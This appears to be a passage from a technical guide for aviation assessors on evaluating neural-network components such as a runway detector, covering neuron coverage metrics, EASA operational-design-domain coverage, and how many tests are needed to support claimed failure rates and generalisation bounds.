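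Coverage rose only slightly more with the wrong answers than with the harmless misspellings. In models of the same general design as Llama-2, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the wrong answers and by 21.6 points with the misspellings. Over all the criteria except one unstable family, the average difference was about 0.3 points. Most of the increase comes from adding new text of any kind. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so the measures do respond to errors, but far too weakly for an assessor to use.

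Earlier work on image networks supports the same conclusion. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2019 finding by Li and colleagues that adversarial examples are spread throughout the regions into which coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour. If so, a test set can include inputs from every region and still miss the errors in each. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 study in which Harel-Canada and colleagues modified an attack to also seek higher neuron coverage, which made it worse at finding adversarial examples.

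Yang and colleagues repeated and extended a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues, which found that networks did not steadily improve when developers retrained them on tests that raised coverage. The new study used four sets of images and nine networks. The team altered training images, for example by rotating or blurring them, and kept those that the network got wrong. They then retrained one copy of the network on images that raised coverage and another on images that did not, and compared the copies on 11 measures of quality, most of which concerned resistance to attack. None of the differences was statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487). These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they give developers no reason to prefer images that raise coverage.

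In the same study, attacks computed from the weights caused significantly more errors than coverage-guided testing did (p < 0.001). An assessor who has the weights should therefore try attacks before coverage-guided testing. But the two methods seem to find different errors. Retraining a network to resist the attacks did not fix the failures that coverage-guided testing had found, and the reverse was also true.

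### Does a higher score mean a better network?

Dong and colleagues asked whether networks with higher coverage are more robust. They trained 25 networks on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), attacked each one in three ways, and retrained it on the results of each attack, which gave them 100 networks in total. They measured coverage on the same test images throughout and compared it with, among other things, the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an attacker must change an image before the network's answer can change.

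The comparison used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank the networks in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For neuron coverage and the CLEVER scores, τ was between −0.16 and −0.29. If there are no ties, a value of −0.2 means that the network with higher coverage has the lower robustness score in 60% of pairs. The relationship is weak, but it is the opposite of what the inventors of coverage measures hoped for. The networks whose coverage rose most with the added attack images also did not gain more robustness from retraining.

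These results concern small image networks and one kind of failure, and the correlations varied between families of networks. They also come from comparing networks on a fixed test set, so they do not directly show whether a test set with higher coverage would find more errors in a single network.

### Coverage and variety

Coverage does better as a measure of how varied a test set is. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with sets made up of slightly altered copies of a few texts. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion. It did so in 30 of 33 when they compared texts from one category with texts from two.

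In one exception, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.25 on BERT, a smaller language model, was 100% for both the varied texts and the near-copies. A tester could not use a perfect score there to tell a reasonable test set from a very poor one.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object to this kind of experiment in principle. They argue that ranking test sets by variety, and then judging a coverage criterion by whether it reproduces that ranking, assumes that coverage and variety are the same thing. The objection seems right to the extent that variety is not the goal, since an assessor wants to find failures and a varied test set is useful only if it helps find them. There may also be simpler ways to measure variety. Kim and colleagues describe Input Domain Coverage, in which a separate network reduces each input to a few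 features and the tester counts which combinations of features occur in the tests. The method does not use the inside of the network under test, and they report that it correlates strongly with finding faults.

### Newer criteria

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists further criteria proposed in 2022, 2023 and 2024. One of the most prominent is NeuraL Coverage (NLC), from 2023, which uses no thresholds. For each layer, it measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary over the test set and how strongly they vary together.

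Kim and colleagues argue that NLC should not count as a coverage criterion because its score, which is based on variance, can fall when tests are added. Suppose two tests make a neuron output 10 and −10. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 100. Adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) ÷ 4 = 62.5, even though the set still includes the original tests.

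NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If 10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two tests are ignored. If 5 and −5 come first, all four are kept and the score is 62.5. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, reordering the same tests could lower the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer can't tell from the score whether testing is complete. Ren and colleagues had a similar problem on language models, where the original version's score fell whenever they added adversarial texts.

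### The blind spots that tests and training share

These measures have a more basic problem, which better formulas probably cannot solve. They all count parts of the trained network, which is shaped by its training data. Suppose again that the training pictures show only asphalt runways, and that the developer draws the test pictures from the same collection. The test pictures can activate every neuron and reach every section of every training range, because the training pictures set those ranges. Coverage can then be 100% although nobody has tested the network on grass runways.

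Under DO-178C, a requirement to handle grass runways would lead to a test on grass, whatever the coverage figure. Neuron coverage has no such link to the requirements.

The objection also applies to boundary coverage, which rewards tests that push neurons outside their training ranges. A picture of a grass strip might do that, but so might a harmless disturbance, as the misspelled texts did. An unfamiliar input can also leave every neuron within its range. Suppose the small network's training data contained only (0.6, 0.2), (0.7, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.5). Neuron 1's outputs then ran from 0 to 0.4 and neuron 2's from 0 to 0.6, and the two were never on together. The input (0.9, 0.6) gives outputs of 0.3 and 0.5, which turns both neurons on but keeps each within its range.

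### What the measures may still be good for

*The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* (Ashmore and Banks, 2021), presented for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, gives perhaps the fairest defence of these measures. Ashmore had helped to design the MC/DC-like criteria. He and Banks concede that coverage works for ordinary software under four conditions, none of which holds for a network: the requirements are complete, engineers can break them down into parts small enough to code, behaviour follows closely from structure, and coverage is easy to measure. On optimized hardware, it may not even be possible to read the outputs of individual neurons.

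But they suggest five other uses, and the later experiments support some better than others. Developers could use the measures to decide whether more training data would be worthwhile, or to compare how the network processes the training data and an independent test set. The results on variety give some support to both uses.

Developers could also use coverage to generate new tests. Ren and colleagues produced 10,000 altered texts at random, and 1,589 of them fooled the model. When they kept building on texts that raised any of three coverage measures, 2,045 fooled it, compared with 1,604 when they used neuron coverage alone. Combining measures can therefore help find errors, although a developer with the weights can probably find more through attacks.

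Ashmore and Banks also suggest that a developer should select the better covered of two networks that perform about equally well. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the negative correlations that Dong and colleagues found, and an assessor should not accept it as an argument for a network's safety.

Their remaining suggestion is to record which activations are normal and watch for unusual ones when the network is in use. This could help even if coverage does not show that testing is complete, provided that unusual activations coincide with errors. The applicant would have to demonstrate that for the particular network. A monitor that checks each neuron separately can also miss an unfamiliar input, as the example of (0.9, 0.6) shows.

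### How much weight to give a coverage figure

An assessor should give a high coverage figure almost no weight as evidence that a network meets its requirements. An assessor cannot convert 98% neuron coverage into a rate of missed runways, and high coverage does not make up for too few tests or for a condition that the tests omit. A low figure is worth investigating because the test set may be too uniform, but the threshold may also be too high, or the network may contain neurons that no realistic input activates.

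If an applicant submits a coverage figure, the assessor should ask for the exact criterion, the threshold, the layers included, and evidence that the applicant fixed all of these before the tests. It also helps to ask for the same figure on a deliberately poor test set, such as 100 daylight pictures of one asphalt runway. If the full test set scores 98% and the poor one 96%, the measure barely distinguishes the two sets and the assessor can disregard it. If the poor set scores 40%, the full set exercises the network more widely, which is modest evidence of its variety. The assessor loses very little if a supplier keeps the network sealed and nobody outside can compute neuron coverage.

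## Checking that the test data cover the operating conditions

One way to check the test data is to list the conditions that the aircraft will meet and see whether the data include each of them. This is more direct than measuring code coverage or neuron coverage, neither of which shows whether the network has been tested on a grass runway. EASA makes this method a central part of learning assurance, its name for planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model. A condition missing from the test data is also easier to act on than a gap in neuron coverage, because an engineer knows what "night with heavy rain" means and can collect pictures of it.

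### Writing down the conditions

The applicant first writes the requirements for the network, then defines its operational design domain (ODD) as a set of parameters with ranges. EASA distinguishes the ODD, which applies to the part of the system containing the network, from the operational domain of the whole system. For example, an aircraft may be allowed to fly in rain that is too heavy for a network that relies on camera images. The ODD may also need parameters that pilots would not normally list, such as image contrast or blur from vibration.

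The six parameters of the invented runway detector all describe the surroundings, but a real ODD must also specify the aircraft's position and orientation. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) does this for a network that finds runways in camera images. It limits the aircraft to between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the aiming point, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and at most 4 degrees to either side, and also limits yaw, pitch and roll. Adding these six parameters to the invented example, with four values each, would raise the number of combinations from 4,096 to 4¹², or about 16.8 million.

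Cappi and colleagues also narrowed their ODD when the task proved too hard. A network that detects runways can hardly select between two parallel ones, so they required that the aircraft be on the approach to only one. They note that such a restriction has to be negotiated with the system's designers. It can rule out many flights, since airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), which extends the same collection of runway images to those airports.

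The applicant next sets data quality requirements, which state how accurate the data and labels must be, where the data may come from, and how complete, representative and independent the data sets must be. The applicant must then check the data against these requirements. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports such a check on the original LARD collection. Only 7,868 of 12,212 training images, about 64%, were inside the study's ODD. Without this check, an applicant may count many images that provide no evidence about the ODD.

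### Labels and independence

Wrong labels can make a test meaningless, especially when the permitted error rate is low. If 5 of 1,000 test approaches have wrong labels, a perfect runway detector will seem wrong on 0.5% of them, five times the permitted miss rate of 0.1%. Bougacha and colleagues found that a public database of runway corners was usually a few metres off, enough to make their labels unusable. They corrected the positions by photographing each runway end from above in the simulator and training a second network to find the markings. This is practical for hundreds of airports, but someone then has to check the second network, because its errors become errors in the labels.

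EASA wants separate data sets for training, tuning and the final test. For safety-related uses, the test set should share no data points with the other two. That rule would still let a developer split the frames of one landing approach between the sets. Bougacha and colleagues applied a stricter rule and split the list of airports in half, so that no runway in the test set had appeared in training.

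The test data can also lose their independence later. If the network fails the final test on pictures taken at dusk, and the developer retrains it until it passes the same test, the test pictures have influenced its training. EASA warns that repeating the test this way may invalidate the test set and require a new one. An assessor should therefore ask how many times the applicant ran the final test, and on which data.

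### Counting pairs of conditions

Completeness means that every relevant condition appears in the data. EASA suggests dividing the space of conditions into small boxes and counting the data points in each. For the runway detector, the boxes are the 4,096 combinations of parameter values, and few applicants could film an approach under every one. Pairwise coverage is easier to achieve because it requires only that every pair of values from two different parameters appear together somewhere in the data. Six parameters form 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 pairs, and each pair of parameters has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which gives 15 × 16 = 240 value pairs to cover.

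To compute the coverage, the applicant tags each test approach with its six values and ticks off the 15 value pairs that it contains. It is best to count approaches rather than pictures, because 300 frames of one approach are still only one example of its conditions. This is one of the 15 tables for an invented test set of 1,000 approaches:

| | No rain | Light rain | Moderate rain | Heavy rain |
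|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full daylight | 410 | 90 | 40 | 12 |
| Low sun | 120 | 25 | 9 | 3 |
| Dusk | 95 | 22 | 8 | 2 |
| Night | 130 | 26 | 8 | 0 |

If the other 14 tables have no empty cells, the pairwise coverage is 239 of 240 pairs, or 99.6%. About 20 well-chosen approaches could cover all 240 pairs, since each covers 15.

Under EASA's objective LM-16, the applicant should confirm that verification of the trained model is complete. The objective doesn't mention pairs, but the means of compliance that EASA anticipates include an evaluation of the model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". EASA anticipates the same for the part of the system that contains the deployed model. So the applicant has to report how well the network performed across these pairs, not just which pairs were tested.

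EASA does not say how finely to divide each parameter, and the coverage figure depends on this choice. If the applicant merges moderate and heavy rain into one value, the empty cell disappears and coverage rises to 100% without any new pictures. The assessor should ask for the reasons behind each division, and for evidence that the applicant chose it before counting.

With finer divisions, even a very large data set can leave most of the space empty. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, examined 1.97 million rows of simulation data for VerticalCAS, a research system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided the difference in altitude into 100 steps, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, giving 192,000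 combinations. The data covered 6,455 of them, or 3.36%. Nobody had designed the simulations to cover the space, so low coverage is unsurprising, but a reader could not have inferred it from the number of rows alone.

The team then removed combinations that it considered impossible or harmless. For example, if the other aircraft flies level and the pilot's own can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, an altitude difference of more than 420 feet cannot shrink to a near-collision (100 feet) within 6 seconds. This kind of exclusion is sound because it follows from physics. The team also removed all encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, which is harder to accept. Such an encounter is harmless only if the network doesn't tell the pilot to turn back towards the other aircraft, and a test should look for that kind of error. The two exclusions left 76,416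 combinations, of which the data covered 2.62%. Engineers can use the list of missing combinations to generate new simulations.

### Closing a gap

The applicant can fill the empty cell for night with heavy rain by filming or simulating approaches in those conditions. Simulation is cheaper, but Bougacha and colleagues report that virtual globes such as Google Earth cannot show clouds or changing weather and offer little support for night scenes, whereas flight simulators can show both. They limited their ODD to good weather, partly so that they could compare images from all their sources. EASA would ideally like the test set to consist of real data, supplemented by synthetic data. Thirty simulated approaches would fill the cell, but the applicant would still have to show that simulated rain affects the network in the same way as real rain on a lens.

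The applicant can instead narrow the ODD. EASA allows the range of one parameter to depend on another, so the ODD could permit heavy rain by day but only moderate rain at night. This removes 256 of the 4,096 combinations and the one uncovered pair, so coverage becomes 239 out of 239 even though the network has not improved. Pilots must then not rely on the lamp in heavy rain at night, and a person or a system has to recognize those conditions in flight.

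### Why completeness and the right proportions conflict

A test set is representative if conditions occur in it as often as they will in service. A representative set therefore contains few examples of rare conditions, although a complete test set needs many.

Suppose 2 in 1,000 real approaches take place at night in heavy rain, and that the network misses the runway in 10% of these but in only 0.05% of all others. Its miss rate in service is 0.002 × 10% + 0.998 × 0.05% = 0.07%, which is within the limit of 0.1%. A test set with equal numbers in all 16 cells of the table would give a miss rate of 10% ÷ 16 + 0.05% × 15 ÷ 16 = 0.67%, and the network would seem to fail badly. A representative set of 1,000 approaches would contain about two at night in heavy rain, and the network would get both right with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The applicant would then probably never learn how often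 the network misses the runway at night in heavy rain.

The applicant can avoid this problem by testing enough approaches in each condition, reporting the results for each condition separately, and then weighting them by how often that condition occurs. The weights must come from reliable sources, such as weather records and flight schedules. Cappi and colleagues point out that the weights may differ between airports.

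Statistical measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence can show how far a data set is from the intended proportions. This divergence is the sum of p × ln(p ÷ q) over all values, where p is the intended share of a value and q is its share in the data. It is 0 for a perfect match. If 70% of approaches should be in full daylight and 10% in each of three other kinds of light, a test set with 25% of each has a divergence of 0.7 × ln 2.8 + 3 × 0.1 × ln 0.4 = 0.45. A second paper on collision avoidance, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), includes an interpretation scale that would rate this set "poor", even though it has equal shares of all four kinds of light.

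That paper also gives an example from real simulation data, in which the altitude differences covered about 90 of 100 steps. Most lay within 500 feet of zero, though, while the intended distribution was much wider. The divergence between the two distributions was 1.04, a clear "fail". But the intended distribution was an expert's assumption, and a second measure, Cramér's V, rated the same data "good", which is hard to reconcile with how concentrated they were. EASA wants the applicant to set the requirements for the method in advance, to prevent justification after the fact.

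Whether the applicant starts by checking the proportions or by looking for missing combinations, they should check the proportions again at the end, because adding data for missing combinations changes the proportions. The team recommends correcting the proportions first; its reason is that new data would invalidate an earlier check of completeness, but adding data cannot remove a combination that the data already cover.

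Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*. They argue that image collections filled category by category are quota samples, like a street survey that stops once it has 50 men and 50 women. Such a sample gives reliable estimates only if, among other things, selection within each category is close to random. A developer who needs 25 approaches at dusk in light rain will probably take them from the nearest airports, and controlling more factors leaves the same problem in the factors that remain. They accept that a complete record of some process, such as every X-ray that one hospital takes in a year, can serve as a random sample. The equivalent here would be every approach that a fleet flies in a year, but that would represent only that fleet's routes. Their argument undermines error rates computed from hand-picked pictures,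 but not the search for gaps, since an empty cell is a gap however the developer filled the others.

### What the MLEAP project found

A few named parameters describe a picture only roughly, and EASA accepts that nobody can list every possible background. It commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, partly to find better ways to assess such data. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports trials on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The researchers first tried methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on these tasks.

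One method EASA took up from the project's interim report is principal component analysis, which reduces each data point to two or three numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible. An engineer plots the points and looks for dense clusters and empty areas, either of which may indicate that the data are incomplete. A plot without empty areas is weaker evidence about completeness, because a gap in the full data can disappear when thousands of dimensions are reduced to two.

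The consortium dismissed few methods but found none sufficient alone. Most had not been designed to measure completeness or representativeness, and all gave "fuzzy" information that experts had to analyse. The trials gave usable results for tables and images, but not for numerical representations of speech. An applicant who presents a single completeness score for a set of images is therefore claiming more than this project could support. The assessor should ask which methods the applicant combined and what the experts concluded from each.

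### What a full table can hide

The runway detector's ODD has a parameter for rain but none for water on the ground. Shortly after a shower, with the sun low, a wet runway can reflect so much light that its markings disappear. Such an approach would be tagged "low sun" and "no rain", and the table above already has 120 approaches in that cell, perhaps all on dry runways. Coverage can therefore reach 100% without a single picture of glare. EASA's safeguard is to have experts review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other, but the experts can overlook glare too.

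Recent work offers two ways to make the list depend less on what experts remember. EASA sets objectives for the ODD but prescribes no method for meeting them, so Werner proposes a top-down one. The developer describes how people will use the system, defines the operational domain, breaks the system into functions, and then derives the network's ODD. For collision avoidance, this method produced a more detailed ODD than earlier attempts. Describing how a pilot lands after a shower might well remind the developer to list the wet runway.

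*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) derives the operational design domain (ODD) from recorded data. Each recorded condition gives nearby conditions a score between 0 and 1, which falls with distance. The scores combine as 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…, so scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold. This method can capture dependencies that a list of ranges misses, such as how landing speed varies with the weather. But it works only with recorded parameters, so it would miss glare if the data included no measurement of reflected light. The check can also be circular, because if the applicant derives the ODD from the same collection that supplies the tests, a condition missing from that collection will not appear as a gap.

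Pairwise coverage can also miss failures that need three conditions at once. The network might cope with any two of low sun, a concrete runway and nearby water, but fail when all three occur together. The six parameters have 20 × 64 = 1,280 combinations of three values, or triples. Each approach covers 20 triples, so 20 approaches that cover every pair leave at least 880 triples untested. Pairwise testing relies on most failures depending on no more than two conditions, but nothing about a network guarantees this, since each neuron adds up many inputs. Counting the triples covered requires no new tags and very little computing, so an assessor can reasonably ask for that figure too.

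Finally, a cell counts as covered once it contains one test. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that someone has tested the condition, not that the network behaves correctly in it. Even a correct answer proves little, because a network that misses one runway in ten at night in heavy rain still has a 90% chance of passing a single test in those conditions. The applicant needs to test many more approaches to support a claim about the miss rate in that cell, and the number depends on the rate claimed.

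## How many tests support a claimed failure rate

Completing 1,000 test approaches without a miss is not enough to show that a runway detector misses at most 1 in 1,000. A detector with a slightly higher miss rate would still have about a 37% chance of getting the same result. To support the claim, the applicant needs about 3,000 approaches without a miss.

### The rule for clean tests

Suppose the detector misses the runway with probability p on each approach, and the approaches are independent, so that a miss on one makes a miss on another neither more nor less likely. The probability of n approaches without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The applicant chooses n so that a detector with an unacceptable p would rarely produce a clean record. If "rarely" means at most 5% of the time:

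(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3 ÷ p

For p = 0.001, n is 2,995, so after 2,995 approaches without a miss, the applicant can claim a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 "with 95% confidence". Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that if the true rate were above 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no misses in that many approaches would be at most 5%. This does not mean that the detector has a 95% probability of meeting the limit.

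If the detector misses once, the applicant needs the probability of at most one miss to be 5% or less, and so on for more misses:

| Misses in the test | Approaches needed to claim 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | about 7,750 |

The applicant has to choose a row before testing. An applicant who plans a test that allows no misses, sees one, and then extends the test to 4,740 approaches gives a bad detector a second chance to pass. A detector exactly at the limit then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

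Good detectors also often fail under this rule. A detector with half the permitted miss rate has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 approaches without a miss. It has a 46% chance of passing the longer test, which allows three misses, so an applicant whose detector is only moderately better than required should plan for the longer test.

Supporting a failure rate for each condition separately takes more tests. Showing a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 in each of the 16 combinations of light and rain would take 16 × 2,995 = 47,920 approaches without a failure. Showing at most 1 in 100 in each combination would take 299 approaches apiece, or 4,784 in total, and these tests would probably expose a detector that misses one runway in ten at night in heavy rain. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly estimates the failure probability of self-driving vehicles separately for each type of situation.

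### Why video frames are not separate tests

Recording 300 frames during an approach instead of one adds almost no evidence, because the sun and the runway surface hardly change during that time. Suppose the detector fails whenever the low sun glares off a wet runway, which happens on 1 approach in 100. The probability that ten approaches include no glare is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%, so an applicant who records 300 frames on each would probably have 3,000 correct frames. Putting n = 3,000 into the rule would then give a claimed miss rate of 0.1%, when the true rate is 1%.

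*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures could, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) say independence is at best an approximation for a monitor that makes one decision after another in a moving car.

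Whole approaches can be statistically dependent too. A hundred approaches to one airport on one sunny afternoon share the same light, runway and camera, so they may provide little more evidence than a handful of independent approaches. The assessor should ask how many different days, airports and aircraft the test covers, as well as how many approaches.

### One failure per billion hours

An aircraft that flies 20 approaches a day can complete 3,000 in five months, so testing alone could support the failure rate required for a warning lamp. For automatic landing, where a false report is catastrophic, the usual limit in civil aviation is less than one such failure per billion flying hours. By the same rule, supporting that rate would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

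Even a large fleet would not fly enough hours to confirm a rate of one failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that, at this rate, 1,000 aircraft have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. This implies that the fleet would fly roughly 100 million hours before retiring, a thirtieth of what the test requires. The requirement is still reasonable, since an aircraft has many critical systems.

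Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the obvious shortcuts, including fixing each fault that testing reveals and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a curve to data from an experiment in which the failure rate of one program fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. According to the curve, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Common faults show up early and rare ones remain, so each further improvement takes more testing. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

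Testing faster than real time helps only if the system normally receives inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month, tested at ten inputs a second, could reach the target in 16 days. A flight-control system already processes ten or more inputs a second, so the same test would take over a million years. Computers have since become much faster. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible, but argued that confidence then depends on whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers are trustworthy.

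Redundancy is an attractive shortcut, but it relies on versions failing independently. Suppose three separately written programs each fail once in a million executions, and the system fails only when at least two fail together. If their failures are independent, the system fails about 3 times in 10¹² executions. At one execution a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, Butler and Finelli estimate that the failure probability could be as high as about 1% per hour. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. This seems to apply equally to neural networks. Two runway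 networks may both miss the runway in glare, even if different teams trained them.

The failure rate that testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing the applicant can carry out, so there is no universal limit. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that other authors had credited them with fixed limits such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognizes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

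### Crediting evidence from before the tests

An applicant usually knows something about a product before the final test, and might reasonably want credit for that knowledge. The assessor can give this credit using Bayesian inference, by expressing what they already believe about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updating it with the test results.

Without strong prior beliefs, Bayesian inference doesn't shorten the test much. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system's reliability and sees t hours without failure should give even odds that the next t hours will also be free of failure. To give even odds of a billion failure-free hours, this observer must first see a billion hours without failure.

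Strong beliefs are hard to justify. Few people can defend a complete prior distribution, and when the tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the distribution's details. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor therefore states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000". Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

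Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most some engineering goal ε, and let p be the less demanding limit that the applicant wants to claim. Zhao and colleagues prove a general result that, after n tests without failure, comes down to:

confidence in p = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The worst case is easy to picture. If the product meets its goal, it only just does so. If it does not, its failure rate is only just above p, where a run of clean tests is least likely to expose it. With a goal of 1 in 100,000 for the runway detector and a claimed limit of 1 in 1,000, 95% confidence requires:

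| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean approaches needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 755 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 10% | about 5,190 |

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. To show that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical rule requires 275 million miles without a death. If assessors are already 90% confident before testing that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, the required distance falls to 69 million miles, but if they are only 10% confident, it rises to 476 million.

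The argument therefore depends almost entirely on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. There is much less basis for the figure with a network alone. A developer might point to its earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n earlier products succeeded, and we knew nothing else, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so eight successes out of eight would give 90%. But each of those eight must first have been shown to meet the goal of 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 approaches without a failure per product.

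The method also assumes that tests are independent and that the product and its surroundings stay the same. With only this prior statement, no amount of testing can support a claimed failure rate below ε, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the rate is that low. The applicant also must not count the same evidence twice, for instance by using one set of test results both to justify θ and as the n tests.

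Conservative assessment requires many more tests when prior evidence is weak. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider a claim that software has about a 99% probability of handling its next 46 demands without failure. If the assessor's prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough to support the claim. If the assessor commits to only a few features of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, the number rises to 46,861. If one failure occurs during testing, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320 respectively.

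After a network is retrained, an assessor must decide how much weight to give the old version's tests. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose earlier version drove the 69 million clean miles. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse, about 19 million if they are 99% sure, and about 170 million if they are 80% sure. Since retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere, an applicant would struggle to justify even 80% confidence without testing the new version.

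### Generalisation bounds

Machine-learning theory offers another way to reason about unseen inputs. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the generalisation gap that holds with a stated probability. EASA wants the applicant to provide numerical bounds under objective LM-04 and to verify them with the test data under LM-14.

One family of bounds uses only the training data and the complexity of the type of model. The measure of complexity is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs for which the model type can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. A straight line that divides a plane into "yes" and "no" can do this for three suitably placed points but never for four, so its VC dimension is 3. EASA's paper gives this bound, where d is the VC dimension, n the number of training samples and δ the accepted probability that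 the bound fails:

gap < √[(d × ln(2n ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ n]

For a network type with a VC dimension of 1 million, 10 million training pictures and δ = 0.05, the first term is 1,000,000 × ln 20, or about 2,996,000, and the second is about 3. Dividing their sum by 10 million gives 0.30, and the square root is 0.55. A network with no errors in training could therefore be wrong on up to 55% of new pictures, which is worse than tossing a coin. Reducing the gap to 0.001 would take about 17 trillion training pictures.

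The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every network that training could have produced and for any distribution of pictures. Training searches an enormous number of possible networks for one that does well on the training pictures, and the more networks there are, the more likely it is that one does well by luck. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. Some alternatives are misleading. The MLEAP Consortium reports that networks that look better by certain measures based on the size of the weights tend to generalise worse.

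A held-out test set gives a far better bound. If n independent test pictures played no part in developing the network, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives:

gap < √[ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n]

For 100,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, the gap is less than 0.004. The formula does not depend on the size of the network, because the weights are fixed before the test and each picture produces either a right or a wrong answer. A larger network therefore needs no more test pictures than a smaller one. EASA accepts bounds of this kind for now, but notes the drawback that the applicant needs a large test set in addition to the training data.

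Yet 0.004 is four times the runway detector's permitted miss rate. Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare errors because it allows for any error rate. The binomial calculation behind the first table in this section counts the errors directly and gives a tighter limit. If the detector misses 50 of 100,000 independent approaches, Hoeffding's inequality limits the true rate to 0.05% + 0.39% = 0.44%, while the binomial calculation limits it to about 0.063%, which meets the requirement. An applicant whose network has a low error rate should use the binomial calculation.

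An applicant can also appear to satisfy LM-14 with a test set too small to verify their prediction. In the earlier example, with 1 miss in 5,000 training approaches and 3 in 1,000 test approaches, the estimated gap is 0.28 percentage points, which is within a predicted maximum of 0.5. But at 95% confidence, 3 misses in 1,000 are compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 0.8%, and so with a gap of about 0.75 points. The assessor should therefore ask for the upper limit of the gap as well as the estimate.

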